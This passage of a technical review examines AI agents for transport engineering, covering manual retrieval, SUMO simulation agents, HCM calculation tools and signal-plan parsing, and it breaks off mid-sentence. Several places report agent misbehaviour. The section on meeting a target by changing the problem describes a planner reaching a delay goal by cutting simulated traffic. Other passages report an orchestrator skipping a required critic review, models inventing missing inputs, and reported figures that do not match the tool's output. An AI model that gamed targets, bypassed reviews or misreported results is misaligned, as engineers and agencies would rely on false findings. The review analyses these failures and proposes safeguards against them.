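Amaram, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an AI Assistant for Knowledge Management and Workforce Training*, built such a system from 521 documents on road pavement, mostly from state transport departments. They split the documents into chunks of 1,200 characters, roughly 200 words, with no overlap, so a rule and its exception could easily end up in different chunks. The documents date from the 1990s to 2024, and similarity search does not account for their age, so a question about how long a surface treatment lasts might bring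 up a superseded report ahead of the current guide.

The system scored 94.4 percent on a test of whether the top three results captured the relevant material. However, the small model that wrote the answers also judged which retrieved documents were relevant, so the test was poorly suited to detecting relevant material that the search had missed. A separate evaluator agent was told to check whether each answer was clear to beginners, relevant and complete, but its instructions did not include comparing the answer with the source. The system was also weak on figures, which a vision model turned into text for the search. Its description of one pie chart mentioned five segments but gave percentages for only four, which add up to 97.

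Manuals are harder to split into chunks than reports. The MUTCD labels each provision by its level of authority: Standard (mandatory), Guidance, Option or Support. A chunk separated from its heading can lose that label, and the model may then present a suggestion as a requirement. Many provisions also depend on a figure or another section. To preserve this structure, *GEMS-RAG* (Azad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels 5,705 chunks by section and level of authority and links them to the figures and tables they cite. Its system also rejects any citation that doesn't match a real section.

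They then tested 12 general models on 150 questions. The search placed a relevant passage among its first five results for 87 to 88 percent of the questions, though less than half of the text it passed to the models was relevant. The best model, Claude Fable 5, earned full credit on 80 percent of the questions. It did so on 29 of the 30 questions with no answer in the manual and on 91 (76 percent) of the 120 with one. GPT-5.6 did most of the grading and had also helped build the test.

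Most of the lost points came from omitted definitions, exceptions, quantities, thresholds or citations, and few from wrong conclusions. That is a good record for a search assistant, because a designer who opens the cited page will probably see a missing exception, but it is risky for an agent that uses the answer in its next step without seeing the exception. Where a manual sets out a calculation, a developer can turn the procedure into code for the agent to run.

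### A library of procedures

Analysts learn much of how to get a simulation working by trial and error, and even a perfect search of the manuals would not teach it to an agent. *SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has agents learn by trial and error in SUMO. One agent proposes a task that the system's library doesn't yet cover. A second attempts it, repairing its own scripts when they crash. A third, the critic, examines the evidence and either accepts the work or sends it back, with a limit of three attempts. The system then adds whatever seems reusable to the library, either as a procedure (instructions, often with scripts) or as a page of background knowledge.

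The collection started with 5 procedures and 10 pages. About 80 hours of work over five days, run on a laptop mainly with Claude Opus 5, expanded it to 150 procedures and 153 pages, covering topics such as building a junction, calibration and transit priority. All of it is in plain files that an engineer can read and correct.

The critic checked the agent's reasoning as well as whether its code ran. In one task, the second agent built a signal controller that predicts arriving traffic, and its scripts ran properly. The critic rejected the work because the agent had tested only one minimum green time, 8 seconds, and that setting determined most of the controller's decisions. The second attempt tested the design more fairly but did not establish that prediction helped, and this result was recorded in the library. In another task, the agent claimed three times that SUMO could not represent some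 aspect of a shared bicycle fleet. The critic showed each time that it could, so the library gained a page on what SUMO supports instead of a procedure based on a false premise.

Errors still got through. A later maintenance check found two stored scripts that added up a running total of "teleports", SUMO's term for moving a stuck vehicle further along its route, at every time step. If one vehicle teleported at step 100 of a 1,000-step run, such a script would report 901 teleports instead of one. The script wouldn't crash, and every later study that reused it would repeat the error. Because a library can spread mistakes as well as good practice, an agency needs someone to be responsible for it.

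To test whether the library helped, Liu and colleagues wrote two sets of 40 tasks. The easier set starts with building a single junction. The harder set includes a ten-year study of a town that gets a 2 km bypass, with households and jobs relocating in response. Three models attempted every task twice, once with the full system and once without it, in Claude Code, a general agent program. The researchers kept the library fixed during the tests. Claude Opus 5 then judged each result in a separate session, rerunning simulations and checking the reported numbers. The table gives verified successes out of 40.

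| Model | Easier set, without | Easier set, with | Harder set, without | Harder set, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34 | 38 | 19 | 27 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 13 | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 31 | 30 | 10 | 10 |

A gain of four tasks in 40 could be luck, but gains of eight and ten are less likely to be. The stored material seems to account for most of the improvement. On the easier set, DeepSeek solved 34 tasks without the system and 34 with the critic and retries but an empty library. Adding only knowledge pages raised that to 35, adding only procedures raised it to 37, and adding both raised it to 38. For Qwen, the critic and retries added three tasks and the stored material added another seven.

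The judge was the same model that had built most of the library, so the two may share blind spots. A second judge, GLM-5.2, scored the harder set for partial completion. Its average scores were also higher with the library, at 0.940 versus 0.891 for DeepSeek and 0.728 versus 0.674 for Qwen. The extra work raised DeepSeek's bill for the harder set from $157 to $203, but the cost per verified success fell from about $8.30 to $7.50.

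The critic is useful only if the system calls it. In pilot runs, Liu and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Haiku, manage the process. When the working agent submitted a polished report of success, Haiku sometimes treated the whole job as finished and stopped before the critic had reviewed it. The rule requiring a review was written in ordinary language, and a model can overlook such an instruction, whereas a conventional program cannot skip a line of code. Liu and colleagues suggest having an external program check that every required file exists and restart the session if one is missing. Agencies should use the same kind of external check for any review step they consider important.

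### Specialist material and better general models

General models keep improving, so money spent on specialising one may be wasted by the time the work is done. The SimSkill results are the best evidence for this view. DeepSeek solved 34 and 19 tasks without the library, while Qwen solved 23 and 2 with it. An agency that had spent months writing procedures for Qwen would have done better by switching to DeepSeek.

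Fine-tuning is the method most affected by a change of model, because the agency has to repeat the training for each new one. The Wisconsin results also don't show that fine-tuning was needed. A stronger general model, given the blank form, the standard list of strategies and three past plans for similar projects, might outperform all six fine-tuned models. Sheng and colleagues couldn't test the leading commercial models this way because of their privacy rule.

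However, some knowledge will not reach a general model, however capable it becomes, because nobody has published it, such as which of a city's detectors undercounts or what its reviewers rejected last year. Better models can also make more use of specialist material. On the 20 most demanding SimSkill tasks, the library raised DeepSeek's successes from 10 to 16, compared with a rise from 9 to 11 on the other 20 tasks in the harder set. For looking up rules, the retrieval system can matter more than the model. The 12 models tested by Azad and colleagues scored between 85.1 and 88.1 out of 100 overall when they shared the same retrieval system. That system raised the share of answers with full credit by 48 to 50 percentage points over the best of three simpler ones. The researchers designed both the system and the test, which may have inflated the difference, but it is very large.

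The evidence favours keeping specialist material outside the model. An agency can keep its indexed manuals, past plans and written procedures when it changes models, and its staff can read and correct them. Claude Opus 5 did most of the work on the SimSkill library, but the library also helped DeepSeek and Qwen. Fine-tuning makes sense mainly when an agency must use a small local model for privacy reasons and needs output in a fixed form. Even then, three good examples in the prompt are worth trying first.

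The agency will still have to test the procedures with each new model it adopts. GLM-5.2 had the same 150 procedures as the other models but solved no more tasks with them than without them, though its typical cost per task on the easier set fell by about 31 percent.

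## How an agent runs a traffic simulation

SUMO is a set of programs that pass files to one another. When an engineer types "close this street and report the delay", an agent has to run several of these programs in the right order and give each one the right file. The table shows the steps from the map to the answer. Most of the file names come from *Scenario Generation Tools*, part of the documentation for AgentSUMO, a simulation agent built at KAIST, a South Korean university.

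| Step | File it produces | An error that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the map | `.osm` (raw map data) | The area is too small to include the detour |
| Convert it to a network | `.net.xml` (lanes, junctions, signals) | The map lacks a turn lane |
| Close the street | An edited `.net.xml`, or an `.add.xml` with a timed closure | The name matches several road segments and the agent closes the wrong one |
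| Generate demand | `.trips.xml`, then `.rou.xml` (routes) | Old routes still cross the deleted street |
| Write the configuration | `.sumocfg` | It names the old network or omits the closure |
| Run the simulation | `tripinfo.xml` (one record per trip) | Stuck vehicles jump past the closure |
| Read the output | The delay figure | The average omits vehicles that never arrived |

SUMO normally stops with an error message if a route uses a street that no longer exists. Most of the other errors in the table leave the run looking normal.

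### Closing the street

Suppose the engineer wants to close Mill Street from 4 to 6 p.m. The agent downloads a map of the surrounding area from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, and a SUMO program converts it into a network. Agents often define the area as a radius around a place name. If the radius is 500 metres and the nearest parallel street is 600 metres away, the simulated drivers have no route around the closure, so it will look far worse than it would be.

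The agent can then close the street in two ways. For a permanent closure, it can delete the street from the network, but according to AgentSUMO's *Policy Experimentation Tools*, this invalidates any existing route file, so the agent has to generate trips and routes again. For a temporary closure, it can leave the network unchanged and add a small file containing a rerouter, which closes the street for set hours and gives vehicles a new route when they reach certain points.

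Vehicles in SUMO can still use a street that has been closed with a rerouter. According to *Rerouter*, a page of SUMO's manual, a vehicle drives through the closure by default if it has no alternative route, and it also drives through if it doesn't pass a rerouting point before its detour branches off. In March 2021 a user told a SUMO mailing list that vehicles kept using a street the user had closed. A reply signed Jakob explained that the rerouter was in the wrong place and had to be on a street ahead of the closure, where drivers could still turn off. An agent that misplaced the rerouter in this way might report that the closure causes almost no delay.

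Under a stricter setting, vehicles wait in front of the closure until the street reopens, though SUMO may eventually teleport them past it. A vehicle that sets out during the closure and has no other route can cause an error instead. The agent can suppress that error by setting SUMO to ignore all route errors, but according to the manual, this may mask unrelated problems. SUMO then also discards any vehicle whose trip starts on the closed street. The simulation would therefore leave out the residents of Mill Street, which might lower the total delay.

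### Generating the traffic

The trips file lists each vehicle's origin, destination and departure time, and the routes file adds the streets it will take. If the city has an origin-destination table, SUMO can convert it into trips. Otherwise, agents commonly use a SUMO script that generates random trips. In AgentSUMO, the user can ask for light, medium or heavy random traffic, which the software scales to the size of the network. In the tests reported in *AgentSUMO* (Jeong, Chang and Yoon, 2025), "medium" meant 4,230 vehicles an hour around Gangnam Station in Seoul and 3,234 around Times Square in New York, neither of which came from a traffic count.

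Random trips also make it harder to compare the street before and after the closure. If the agent draws new trips on the edited network, the two runs contain different journeys, and part of the change in delay comes from that difference. Keeping the same trips and recomputing only the routes is safer, after deciding what to do with trips that start or end on Mill Street. Even then, SUMO's routing program by default uses travel times on empty roads, so it may send every diverted driver down the same side street, whereas real drivers would spread out once that street filled up.

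The configuration file specifies the network, the routes, any extra files and the simulated hours. If the agent leaves out the file with the rerouter, Mill Street stays open in the simulation. AgentSUMO's run tool simulates only 3,600 seconds by default, which would cover half of this closure.

### Reading the delay

SUMO's *TripInfo* defines three measures that an agent might report as "delay". The trip records have no field with simply that name. Waiting time is the number of seconds a vehicle spends at or below 0.1 metres per second. Time loss is the time lost to driving below the vehicle's ideal speed. Departure delay is the time a vehicle waits before it can enter the network. A car that crawls at walking pace for five minutes on a 50 km/h street has about four and a half minutes of time loss and no waiting time.

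Which vehicles the average includes can matter even more. By default, SUMO writes a trip record only when a vehicle arrives, so the average leaves out the vehicles stuck longest. Suppose 2,000 vehicles try to make a trip. With the street open, they all arrive, taking 300 seconds on average. With it closed, 1,700 arrive after an average of 310 seconds, 200 are still on the road after an average of 1,500 seconds, and 100 have waited an average of 900 seconds to enter the network. The default output shows a delay of only 10 seconds because it omits the 300 vehicles that haven't arrived.

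SUMO's *Statistic Output* gives a fairer comparison, which needs an option that includes unfinished trips:

total time = entered × (average trip time + average departure delay) + still waiting × average wait

If the 1,900 vehicles that entered had no delay in entering, the total with the street closed is 917,000 seconds, or 458.5 seconds per vehicle. The closure therefore adds at least 158.5 seconds per vehicle, nearly 16 times the default figure. The true figure is higher because 300 vehicles have not finished their trips.

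### From scripts to planning agents

Systems from 2023 and 2024, though now dated, established the basic designs. *TrafficGPT* (2023) split a request into smaller problems and called a traffic tool for each, using each result to choose the next action. *Open-TI* (2024) could download a map, run a simulation, and explain the log files and results. *ChatSUMO* (Li, Azfar and Ke, 2024) used the language model more narrowly. The model turned a request for Albany with a three-mile radius and medium traffic into three keywords, and prepared scripts handled the remaining steps. When a user asked to remove a street and several road segments had that name, ChatSUMO asked which one to remove, which is still good practice.

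*SUMO-MCP* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) criticised ChatSUMO and Open-TI as rigid because the language model could only fill in settings for steps a programmer had already put in order. Their system makes SUMO's programs available as tools through the Model Context Protocol and lets the language model choose which to call and when.

AgentSUMO, from November 2025, adds a conversation with the user before the simulation runs. In one test, a transport official asked how closing "one or two lanes" of Teheran-ro, a main road in Seoul, would affect congestion. The agent asked which section and how many lanes would close, what demand data to use and which hours to simulate. It is designed to summarise its plan and wait for approval before running anything complicated. In the simulation, closing one lane for 500 metres increased the average trip time from 442 to 485 seconds.

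These questions fill gaps in the request, but they do not make the model realistic. The Seoul demand data covered 6,200 taxi trips and left out private cars, buses and lorries. AgentSUMO's *Tutorial — Seoul Lane-Closure Timing* describes a later study of the same road, also with 6,200 taxi trips. In that study, the average trip took only 251 seconds before any closure. Changing the set-up had shifted the baseline by 191 seconds, more than four times the effect of the lane closure in the first study. Comparisons within one set-up are more useful. In the later study, a half-hour lane closure at 8:00 raised average time loss by 44 percent, compared with 16 percent for one at 8:30.

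Another result from Jeong and colleagues shows why a program should also check the numbers. For heavy traffic around Gangnam Station, they report an average trip duration of 415 seconds and an average time loss of 519 seconds. A trip cannot lose more time than it takes, so either at least one figure is wrong or the two averages cover different vehicles.

*TrafficSimAgent* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different simulator, MOSS, and goes further by letting language models control individual signals and vehicles while the simulation runs. The system's success rate ranged from 35 percent with a small Mistral model to 78 percent with the largest Qwen model tested.

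### A planner and five workers

An agent that does everything in one long conversation can lose track of which network file is current. Li and Ke (2026), in *Decoupled Intelligence*, published in May, try to prevent this by dividing the work. A planner turns the request into a sequence of steps and assigns each to one of five workers:

- The builder downloads the map and produces the network.
- The modifier removes streets, changes speed limits or adjusts signals.
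- The demand worker generates traffic on the latest network.
- The runner writes the configuration and starts SUMO.
- The analyst extracts results such as mean speed, travel time or waiting time.

The planner and workers use the same language model, Qwen3-30B-Coder, but each has its own instructions, and each worker can use only the tools for its job. A coordinating program keeps a shared record of the files and passes the current ones to each worker. After the modifier removes Mill Street, the record points to the edited network, so the demand worker uses that file and can't send traffic over the deleted street. The worker also doesn't have to retrieve a file name from earlier in a conversation.

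The system has two feedback loops. The first handles execution errors. If a worker's step fails, the program stops, adds the error message to the planner's input, and has the planner generate a new plan. The second handles unmet targets. If the simulation finishes but misses a target, such as the user's limit on average travel time, the analyst describes the shortfall and the planner revises the traffic or the network. After a set number of attempts, the system stops and reports failure.

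Li and Ke compared this design with a single agent that had all the tools and kept the whole history in one conversation. They used 30 tasks at three levels. Basic tasks asked for a local network with a rough level of traffic, intermediate ones added traffic between named places, and complex ones required a change to the network first, such as removing a street. These are the success rates:

| Tasks | Single agent | Planner and workers |
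|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100% | 90% |
| Intermediate | 100% | 100% |
| Complex | 70% | 90% |

The percentages are round, so each level probably had ten tasks. If so, the planner and workers succeeded on 28 tasks and the single agent on 27, and the gap of two complex tasks could easily be due to chance. The evidence for savings in time and text is more convincing. On complex tasks, the average time to a first result fell from 41.4 to 8.3 seconds, and the amount of text the model read and wrote fell by almost half. Savings were similar on the easier levels.

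A separate experiment varied the number of repair attempts. On both intermediate and complex tasks, success rose from 30 percent with no repairs to 50 percent with one, and a second attempt did not raise it further. For complex tasks, token use per successful run was roughly 13,200 with either no repairs or one, and about 18,400 with two (tokens are the word fragments that models process). On basic tasks, success fell from 90 to 80 percent with one repair because the analyst sometimes treated harmless warnings about zero vehicles as serious failures. Success recovered when two repairs were allowed.

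These results are hard to reconcile with the main test, where the same system scored 100 percent on intermediate tasks and 90 percent on complex ones. In this test it scored no more than 50 percent, even with repairs. Li and Ke don't explain the difference, so an agency shouldn't expect 90 percent.

Both experiments counted a run as a success if the system produced a valid configuration and SUMO ran it without errors, whether or not the simulation answered the question. A run that removed Mill Lane instead of Mill Street would still have counted, so none of these percentages is a rate of verified success. The planner's instructions also allow at most five steps, and the standard plan for a network change uses all five on a single run of the edited network. That leaves no run with the street open, so the system can report travel times with Mill Street closed but not how much delay the closure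 adds.

### Meeting a target by changing the problem

The loop for unmet targets needs tighter limits than the one for errors. Suppose the engineer asks for signal timings that keep average delay below 45 seconds while Mill Street is closed. The first simulation, with 2,400 vehicles an hour, gives an average delay of 70 seconds. Retiming two signals reduces this to 62 seconds. The planner then lowers the simulated traffic to 1,700 vehicles an hour, and the delay falls to 41 seconds. The system stops and reports success because the target is met, but 2,400 vehicles an hour would still arrive on the real street.

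Li and Ke's design allows this, because the analyst's feedback can prompt the planner to change either the demand or the network. The planner could do this without misunderstanding its instructions, since it is told to meet the target and nothing marks the number of vehicles as a fact about the city. It could also delete a congested side street or end the simulation before the queue builds up. The results reported for both experiments omit how often this loop met a target and what it changed to do so.

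An analyst may legitimately change the demand when calibrating a simulation. The target is then a measurement, such as a queue that observers counted, and an analyst with only a rough estimate of demand can adjust it to match. But the 45 seconds is a goal, and the engineer wants to meet it with the demand as given. Li and Ke use "calibration" for tuning a simulation to meet a user's performance targets, which blurs the difference between matching a measurement and reaching a goal.

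To prevent this, before the loop starts the engineer lists what the agent may change, in this case the signal timings, and the coordinating program locks everything else: the trips, the street layout, the simulated hours and the formula for delay. It should lock the trips file but not the routes file, because drivers need to be free to take a detour. After each run, the program compares the locked files with the originals and rejects the result if any has changed. The delay formula also has to include vehicles waiting to enter the simulated area. Otherwise the agent could meet the target by using a long red light to keep traffic outside it.

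A loop that tries many signal plans may also pick one that happens to suit the random choices in its simulation runs. SUMO's *Routing* explains that runs with the same inputs give the same result unless the user changes the seed, the number that determines those choices. Li and Ke's workers use seed 42 unless the user asks for another, which makes runs repeatable but means that every plan is tested with the same seed. The coordinating program should therefore test the winning plan with several seeds that the loop has not used.

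These limits will make the agent fail more often, but some failures will be useful. If the best signal plan it finds gives 58 seconds, the engineer has evidence that retiming the signals may not be enough and can consider a shorter closure or different hours.

### Fixed tools or an open command line

Developers also have to decide how much of SUMO the agent can use. They can limit it to a fixed set of tools. AgentSUMO's *Tools* lists 26 tools for SUMO, 13 for handling files, and 6 for querying a database of results. Or they can give the agent a command line, where it can run any SUMO program with any option and write its own scripts.

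The main argument for fixed tools is that developers can build SUMO's rules into them. When AgentSUMO's tool deletes a street, for example, its output includes a flag that the routes need regenerating. An engineer can also inspect 26 tools once, whereas an agent with a command line may write a new script for every study, and someone has to read each one.

Ye and colleagues also found that an agent works faster with fixed tools. In five Chinese urban areas, their agent took an average of 74 seconds and 5 calls to prepare a network and simulation with the tools, compared with 106 seconds and 12.6 calls on the command line. The command-line agent often had to retry because of wrong settings, and in several cases a person had to step in. But loading too many tools at once can slow an agent down. In another test, tasks took an average of 96 seconds when the agent loaded only the groups of tools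 it needed and 168 seconds when it had all of them from the start. With all of them loaded, it sometimes overlooked the right tool and went back to typing commands. These tests date from June 2025, and models have become much better at writing code since then, so the speed advantage of fixed tools has probably shrunk.

The argument for open access is that no catalogue covers everything an analyst might need. In Li and Ke's system, the modifier's instructions list four operations. None of them closes a single lane, although lane closures are among the examples of complex tasks. If the modifier deleted the whole street instead, the run would still count as a success. AgentSUMO's run tool has no input for the random seed or for including unfinished trips. If its developers left SUMO's defaults in place, an agent limited to that tool could not correct the misleading 10-second delay. With command-line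 access, it would only have to add an option or two. Liu and colleagues gave SimSkill open access and had its critic check for silent failures such as empty outputs or vehicles without routes.

I think the fixed catalogue is better for studies that an agency repeats, because reviewers get to know the tools and can compare one study with the next. The command line suits unusual questions, and an engineer who has checked a useful script can add it to the catalogue.

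AgentSUMO's tutorial shows a compromise. To close a lane for half an hour, the agent reads a guide to rerouters, writes the closure file itself and passes it to the fixed run tool. The reviewer has only one short new file to read. The agent could still put the rerouter on the wrong street, but a simple program can catch that by counting the vehicles that enter the closed section during the closure. For Mill Street, any number above zero between 4 and 6 p.m. means the simulation did not fully close the street.

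## Choosing the right calculation and feeding it the right numbers

An agent can finish a Highway Capacity Manual (HCM) procedure in seconds because it doesn't have to build a network or simulate vehicles. It still has to choose the right procedure and inputs. An analysis is procedurally correct when the method suits the question, the road meets the conditions the method was built for, and every input is the quantity the formula calls for, in the right unit. The software usually runs even if one of these requirements isn't met.

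### A correct sum with the wrong input

Suppose one lane of a four-lane highway carries 1,500 cars in the peak hour, 450 of them in the busiest 15 minutes. Drivers there go 45 mph when the road is nearly empty, and for that speed the HCM gives a capacity of 1,900 cars an hour per lane. An agent that divides 1,500 by 1,900 gets 0.79 and reports that about a fifth of the capacity is free.

That is the wrong flow. Traffic varies a good deal within an hour, so engineers base level of service on the busiest 15 minutes, as University of Idaho's *Peak Hour Factor* explains, and express it as an hourly rate. The HCM makes the conversion with a peak hour factor (PHF):

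PHF = hourly volume / (4 × busiest 15 minutes) = 1,500 / (4 × 450) = 0.833

flow rate = hourly volume / PHF = 1,500 / 0.833 = 1,800

The ratio is therefore 0.95, and the lane has only 5 percent to spare.

The mistake also changes the grade. NCHRP's *Multilane Highway Segment Analysis Methodology*, from an online guide to the HCM by a US highway research programme, grades these roads by density, the number of cars per mile of lane. Density is the flow *v* divided by the speed *S*. With these values, and for flows between 1,400 and 1,900, the speed is

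S = 45 − (45 − 1,900/45) × ((v − 1,400) / 500)^1.31

At 1,500 cars an hour the density is 33.6, which is a D, and at 1,800 it is 41.9, which is an E. The agent could do every step of the arithmetic correctly and still report the D. If a planner relied on it and approved a development that added 200 cars an hour, the flow in the busiest quarter-hour would rise to 2,040 an hour, more than the lane can carry.

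### The right method, in the right edition

Beyond the town, the same highway may narrow to one lane each way. The HCM has a different procedure for two-lane highways and a different measure, follower density, which is the number of vehicles per mile stuck behind another vehicle. An agent that kept using the multilane formulas would still produce a density and a letter grade, but the grade would be meaningless for that road. The Oregon Department of Transportation restricts the HCM's highway methods to freeways and stretches of highway where traffic flows without interruption, and it supplies its own default values for Oregon.

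Methods also change between editions. The 2022 edition introduced follower density, according to McTrans, the University of Florida centre that develops the widely used Highway Capacity Software. An agent that learned from older reports could easily use the measures that follower density replaced. Current manuals can mislead an agent too. The text of TxDOT's *Highways* grades two-lane roads on three other measures, including average travel speed, but its table of grades uses follower density. An engineer reading the page would notice the conflict, but a retrieval system might give the agent the paragraph without the table. McTrans now lets users choose between the HCM 7 and HCM 7.1 methods for some freeway segments, so an agent has to report which one it used.

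An agent that picks the right formula can still copy it from a page that misprints it. The online NCHRP guide prints the speed equation above with an exponent of 2.0 in the numerator and 1.31 in the denominator, although its list of parameters gives a single exponent, 1.31. As printed, the equation gives a speed of minus 84 mph at 1,800 cars an hour, which is obviously wrong. At 1,500 cars an hour, it gives a plausible 36.9 mph instead of the correct 44.7, so the error is easier to miss.

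### Putting the manual into tested code

Developers can avoid such copying errors by programming each procedure once, testing it, and having the agent call it. *CrossTraffic* (Tamaru and Ran, April 2026) does this for the HCM's two-lane highway method. Each equation is a function in a code library. Whenever the code changes, automated tests compare its results with examples from the manual and with earlier versions. The agent calls the functions through the Model Context Protocol and can search the manual for explanations, but the library does the calculations.

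An input check sits between the agent and the library. It stores the rules as a graph that links each input to its rules, the conditions under which each rule applies, and the passage the rule comes from. When a request arrives, the check matches the input names to the graph, selects the rules for that type of road, and tests each value. If a value breaks a rule, the check blocks the calculation and cites the source.

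Tamaru and Ran tested the system on five consecutive segments of the River Falls bypass in Wisconsin, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus. Giving Claude 4.5 Sonnet the method as a PDF raised its average error from 6.1 to 9.4. With the tools, all four models had an average error below 0.5.

A PDF would plausibly make things worse. NCHRP's *Two-Lane Highway Segment Analysis Methodology* contains more than thirty equations. The one for the percentage of followers at capacity takes eight coefficients from one of five table rows, chosen by the steepness and length of the grade. A model that reads the wrong row gets a believable number and carries it into the next step. These four models are about a year old, and current ones may read the tables better, but agencies don't need a model to redo this arithmetic for every study.

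The figure of 0.5 is harder to interpret because it averages errors in quantities with different units, such as flow, speed and density. An error of 5 vehicles an hour is trivial, but an error of 5 followers per mile is more than the width of grade C. The correct answers also came from the same library that the tools call. A small error therefore shows that the models passed the right inputs to the library and reported its results accurately, but evidence that the library follows the manual has to come from the library's own tests.

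Tamaru and Ran also compared the library's web calculator with an agent using the tools on the same five segments:

| Segment | Speed in mph, calculator / agent | Followers, calculator / agent | Followers per mile, calculator / agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.17 / 59.33 | 59.36% / 53.8% | 5.41 / 5.35 |
| 2 | 59.90 / 54.14 | 47.98% / 43.0% | 4.32 / 4.90 |
| 3 | 56.70 / 56.56 | 56.59% / 51.3% | 5.38 / 5.15 |
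| 4 | 56.90 / 54.19 | 48.04% / 43.0% | 4.32 / 4.92 |
| 5 | 56.76 / 55.07 | 55.10% / 50.0% | 5.23 / 5.02 |

They attribute the discrepancies to rounding differences between the browser and the server. Such rounding affects digits far beyond the second decimal place, so it can't explain a gap of 5.8 mph on segment 2, or a gap of about five percentage points in followers on every segment. On average, the agent's speeds are off by 2.1 mph and its follower percentages by 5.2 points, which is hard to reconcile with an error below 0.5.

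The HCM's own formula gives a clue to what happened. Follower density equals the share of followers times the flow, divided by the speed, so anyone can work backwards to the flow:

flow = followers per mile × speed / share of followers

The calculator's figures imply a flow of about 539 vehicles an hour on four of the five segments. Those for segment 4 imply 512, perhaps because someone copied the density from segment 2. The agent's figures imply a different flow on each segment, from 553 to 620. Either the agent entered a different traffic volume for each segment, or some of its figures did not come from the calculator.

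Every segment gets a C both ways, which Tamaru and Ran treat as evidence of consistency. But on a highway with a speed limit of 50 mph or more, a C covers densities from 4 to 8 followers per mile, so the density could nearly double without changing the grade. A program that compared every number in the agent's report with the tool's output would be a far stricter test, and easy to write.

### What an input check can catch

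To test the input check, Tamaru and Ran generated 1,000 artificial requests, many with a value just outside a limit, such as a lane width of 12.01 feet. The check rejected all 740 invalid requests and accepted all 260 valid ones.

The five rules listed for this check cover lane width (9 to 12 feet), shoulder width (0 to 8 feet), the class of curve, the type of passing section, and whether a curve is too tight for the design speed. A program can reliably determine that 12.01 is greater than 12, so the perfect score mainly shows that the code applies its rules. None of the rules concerns traffic volume, so the check would pass a flow of either 1,500 or 1,800. It would also accept a lane width of 11 feet when the real lane is 10 feet wide.

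A value that breaks a rule isn't necessarily dangerous either. Tamaru and Ran applied the check to seven virtual towns from CARLA, a simulator for testing automated vehicles. Only 55 to 57 percent of the values in the first two towns passed, partly because their lanes are 13.12 feet wide. They write that, according to the HCM, excessive width encourages unsafe speeds. The formula in the National Academies' *Reliability and Quality of Service Evaluation Methods for Rural Highways* (2024) doesn't support this. It lowers the estimated speed by 0.6 mph for each foot a lane is narrower than 12 feet, and it sets no safety limit. It would add 0.7 mph for a 13.12-foot lane, but that width is outside the formula's intended range.

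Wider lanes are sometimes good design. FHWA's *Lane Width* lists widths of 12 to 30 feet for one-lane ramps and notes that designers widen lanes on curves to make room for long trucks. The engineer should therefore be told that the method does not cover this lane. Calling the lane unsafe might lead someone to redesign a road that has nothing wrong with it.

The towns' tight curves failed for a different reason. The software had classed the streets as 55 mph highways by default. The minimum radius of a curve, in feet, depends on the speed *V* in mph, the banking *e* and the friction *f*:

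R = V² / (15 × (e + f))

With 6 percent banking and typical design values for friction (0.13 at 55 mph and 0.23 at 25 mph), the minimum radius is about 1,060 feet at 55 mph and 144 feet at 25 mph. A street corner with a radius of 190 feet therefore meets the minimum for a 25 mph city street, but the check reported a bad curve because it treated the street as a highway.

An agent is more likely to make this mistake if its library covers only one type of road. An early release of CrossTraffic's *Transportations Library* covered only two-lane highways, though the documentation for *Crate transportations_library* now also lists freeways. If an engineer asks about a road the library doesn't cover, the agent should decline, but the only available tool will accept almost any road if the numbers fit. Tamaru and Ran found agents misclassifying roads, confusing units, and entering values under the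 wrong one of two similar names.

In a few cases the strict input form led the model to make up a missing value instead of asking for it, because the tool would not run with an empty field. For the four-lane highway, the count sheet might give only the hourly total. *Investigation of Peak-Hour Factor at Freeway Segments* notes that the HCM's 2010 edition recommended a default peak hour factor of 0.94 for freeways without local data. An agent that used this default would get a flow of 1,596 and a ratio of 0.84. An engineer might accept the default if it were stated as an assumption, but in the calculator's output it would look like a measurement.

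Developers can fix this by letting the form accept "unknown" and by requiring a source for every value, whether the user, a named document or a default. The form also needs a field for remarks, because agents with tools sometimes ignored information that had no field of its own. They could easily miss a note that the counts come from a holiday weekend.

### Turning an engineer's words into a signal plan

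Traffic signals often run on fixed plans that vary by time of day, and engineers type in the timings by hand. *Chat2SPaT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lets engineers describe a plan in everyday language instead. The language model only turns the description into structured data, and ordinary scripts then calculate when each light changes.

The study tested four models on 306 descriptions in English and Chinese, running each description three times. A plan counted as correct only if every light had the right colour in every second of the cycle, a much stricter standard than checking that the program ran. Overall accuracy ranged from 86 percent with the smallest model to 92 percent with GPT-4o. No single model achieved the abstract's figure of over 94 percent in both languages. GPT-4o reached 94 percent in English and 90 percent in Chinese, while Qwen2.5-72B reached 86 and 95 percent.

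Wang and colleagues sort the models' mistakes into three types. Formatting errors, such as a missing label, are the easiest to repair, and the scripts fix the common ones. In overthinking errors, the model does a calculation nobody asked for. For example, it may be given the start and end of a green light, then also work out the duration and get it wrong. The scripts ignore the duration whenever they have both times.

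Comprehension errors are the hardest to repair. Pedestrians on the northern crossing should walk while westbound traffic goes straight ahead, because the two move side by side. Models sometimes paired them with northbound traffic, probably because both names contain "north", but northbound cars leave the junction over that crossing and would cut across the pedestrians' path. Instructions in the prompt did not reliably prevent the mistake, so Wang and colleagues now have the model write "default" and use a script to fill in the right movement.

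A final check tests every second of the plan for conflicting movements that both have a green light, apart from permitted cases such as left turns that yield to oncoming traffic. It also requires at least seven seconds of walking time. This can catch many dangerous plans, but a safe plan may still differ from the one the engineer wanted. If the engineer asks for "24 seconds" for a left turn, the tool counts the yellow light and the time when all lights are red as part of the 24. If those take 3 and 2 seconds, drivers get 19 seconds of green. An engineer who meant 24 seconds of green would get a plan that passes the check but gives the turn about a fifth less green time than intended.

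### Choosing actions with an optimiser

In Chat2SPaT the engineer has already decided on the plan. *Automating the loop in traffic incident management on highway* (Cercola, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested the same division of labour on decisions still to be made, using incidents on Italian motorways. When a car breaks down or crashes, control-room staff must decide whether to call the police, close a lane or send a tow truck. The paper describes two systems for advising them. In one, GPT-4o mini chose the actions itself after retrieving passages from the motorway operator's 600-page manual and records of similar incidents. In the other, a language model turned the description of the incident into structured data, an optimiser chose the actions, and a language model described them in words.

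The optimiser works from thousands of past incidents, linked in a graph of situations and the actions that followed. It looks for the sequence with the lowest expected cost, where each action costs

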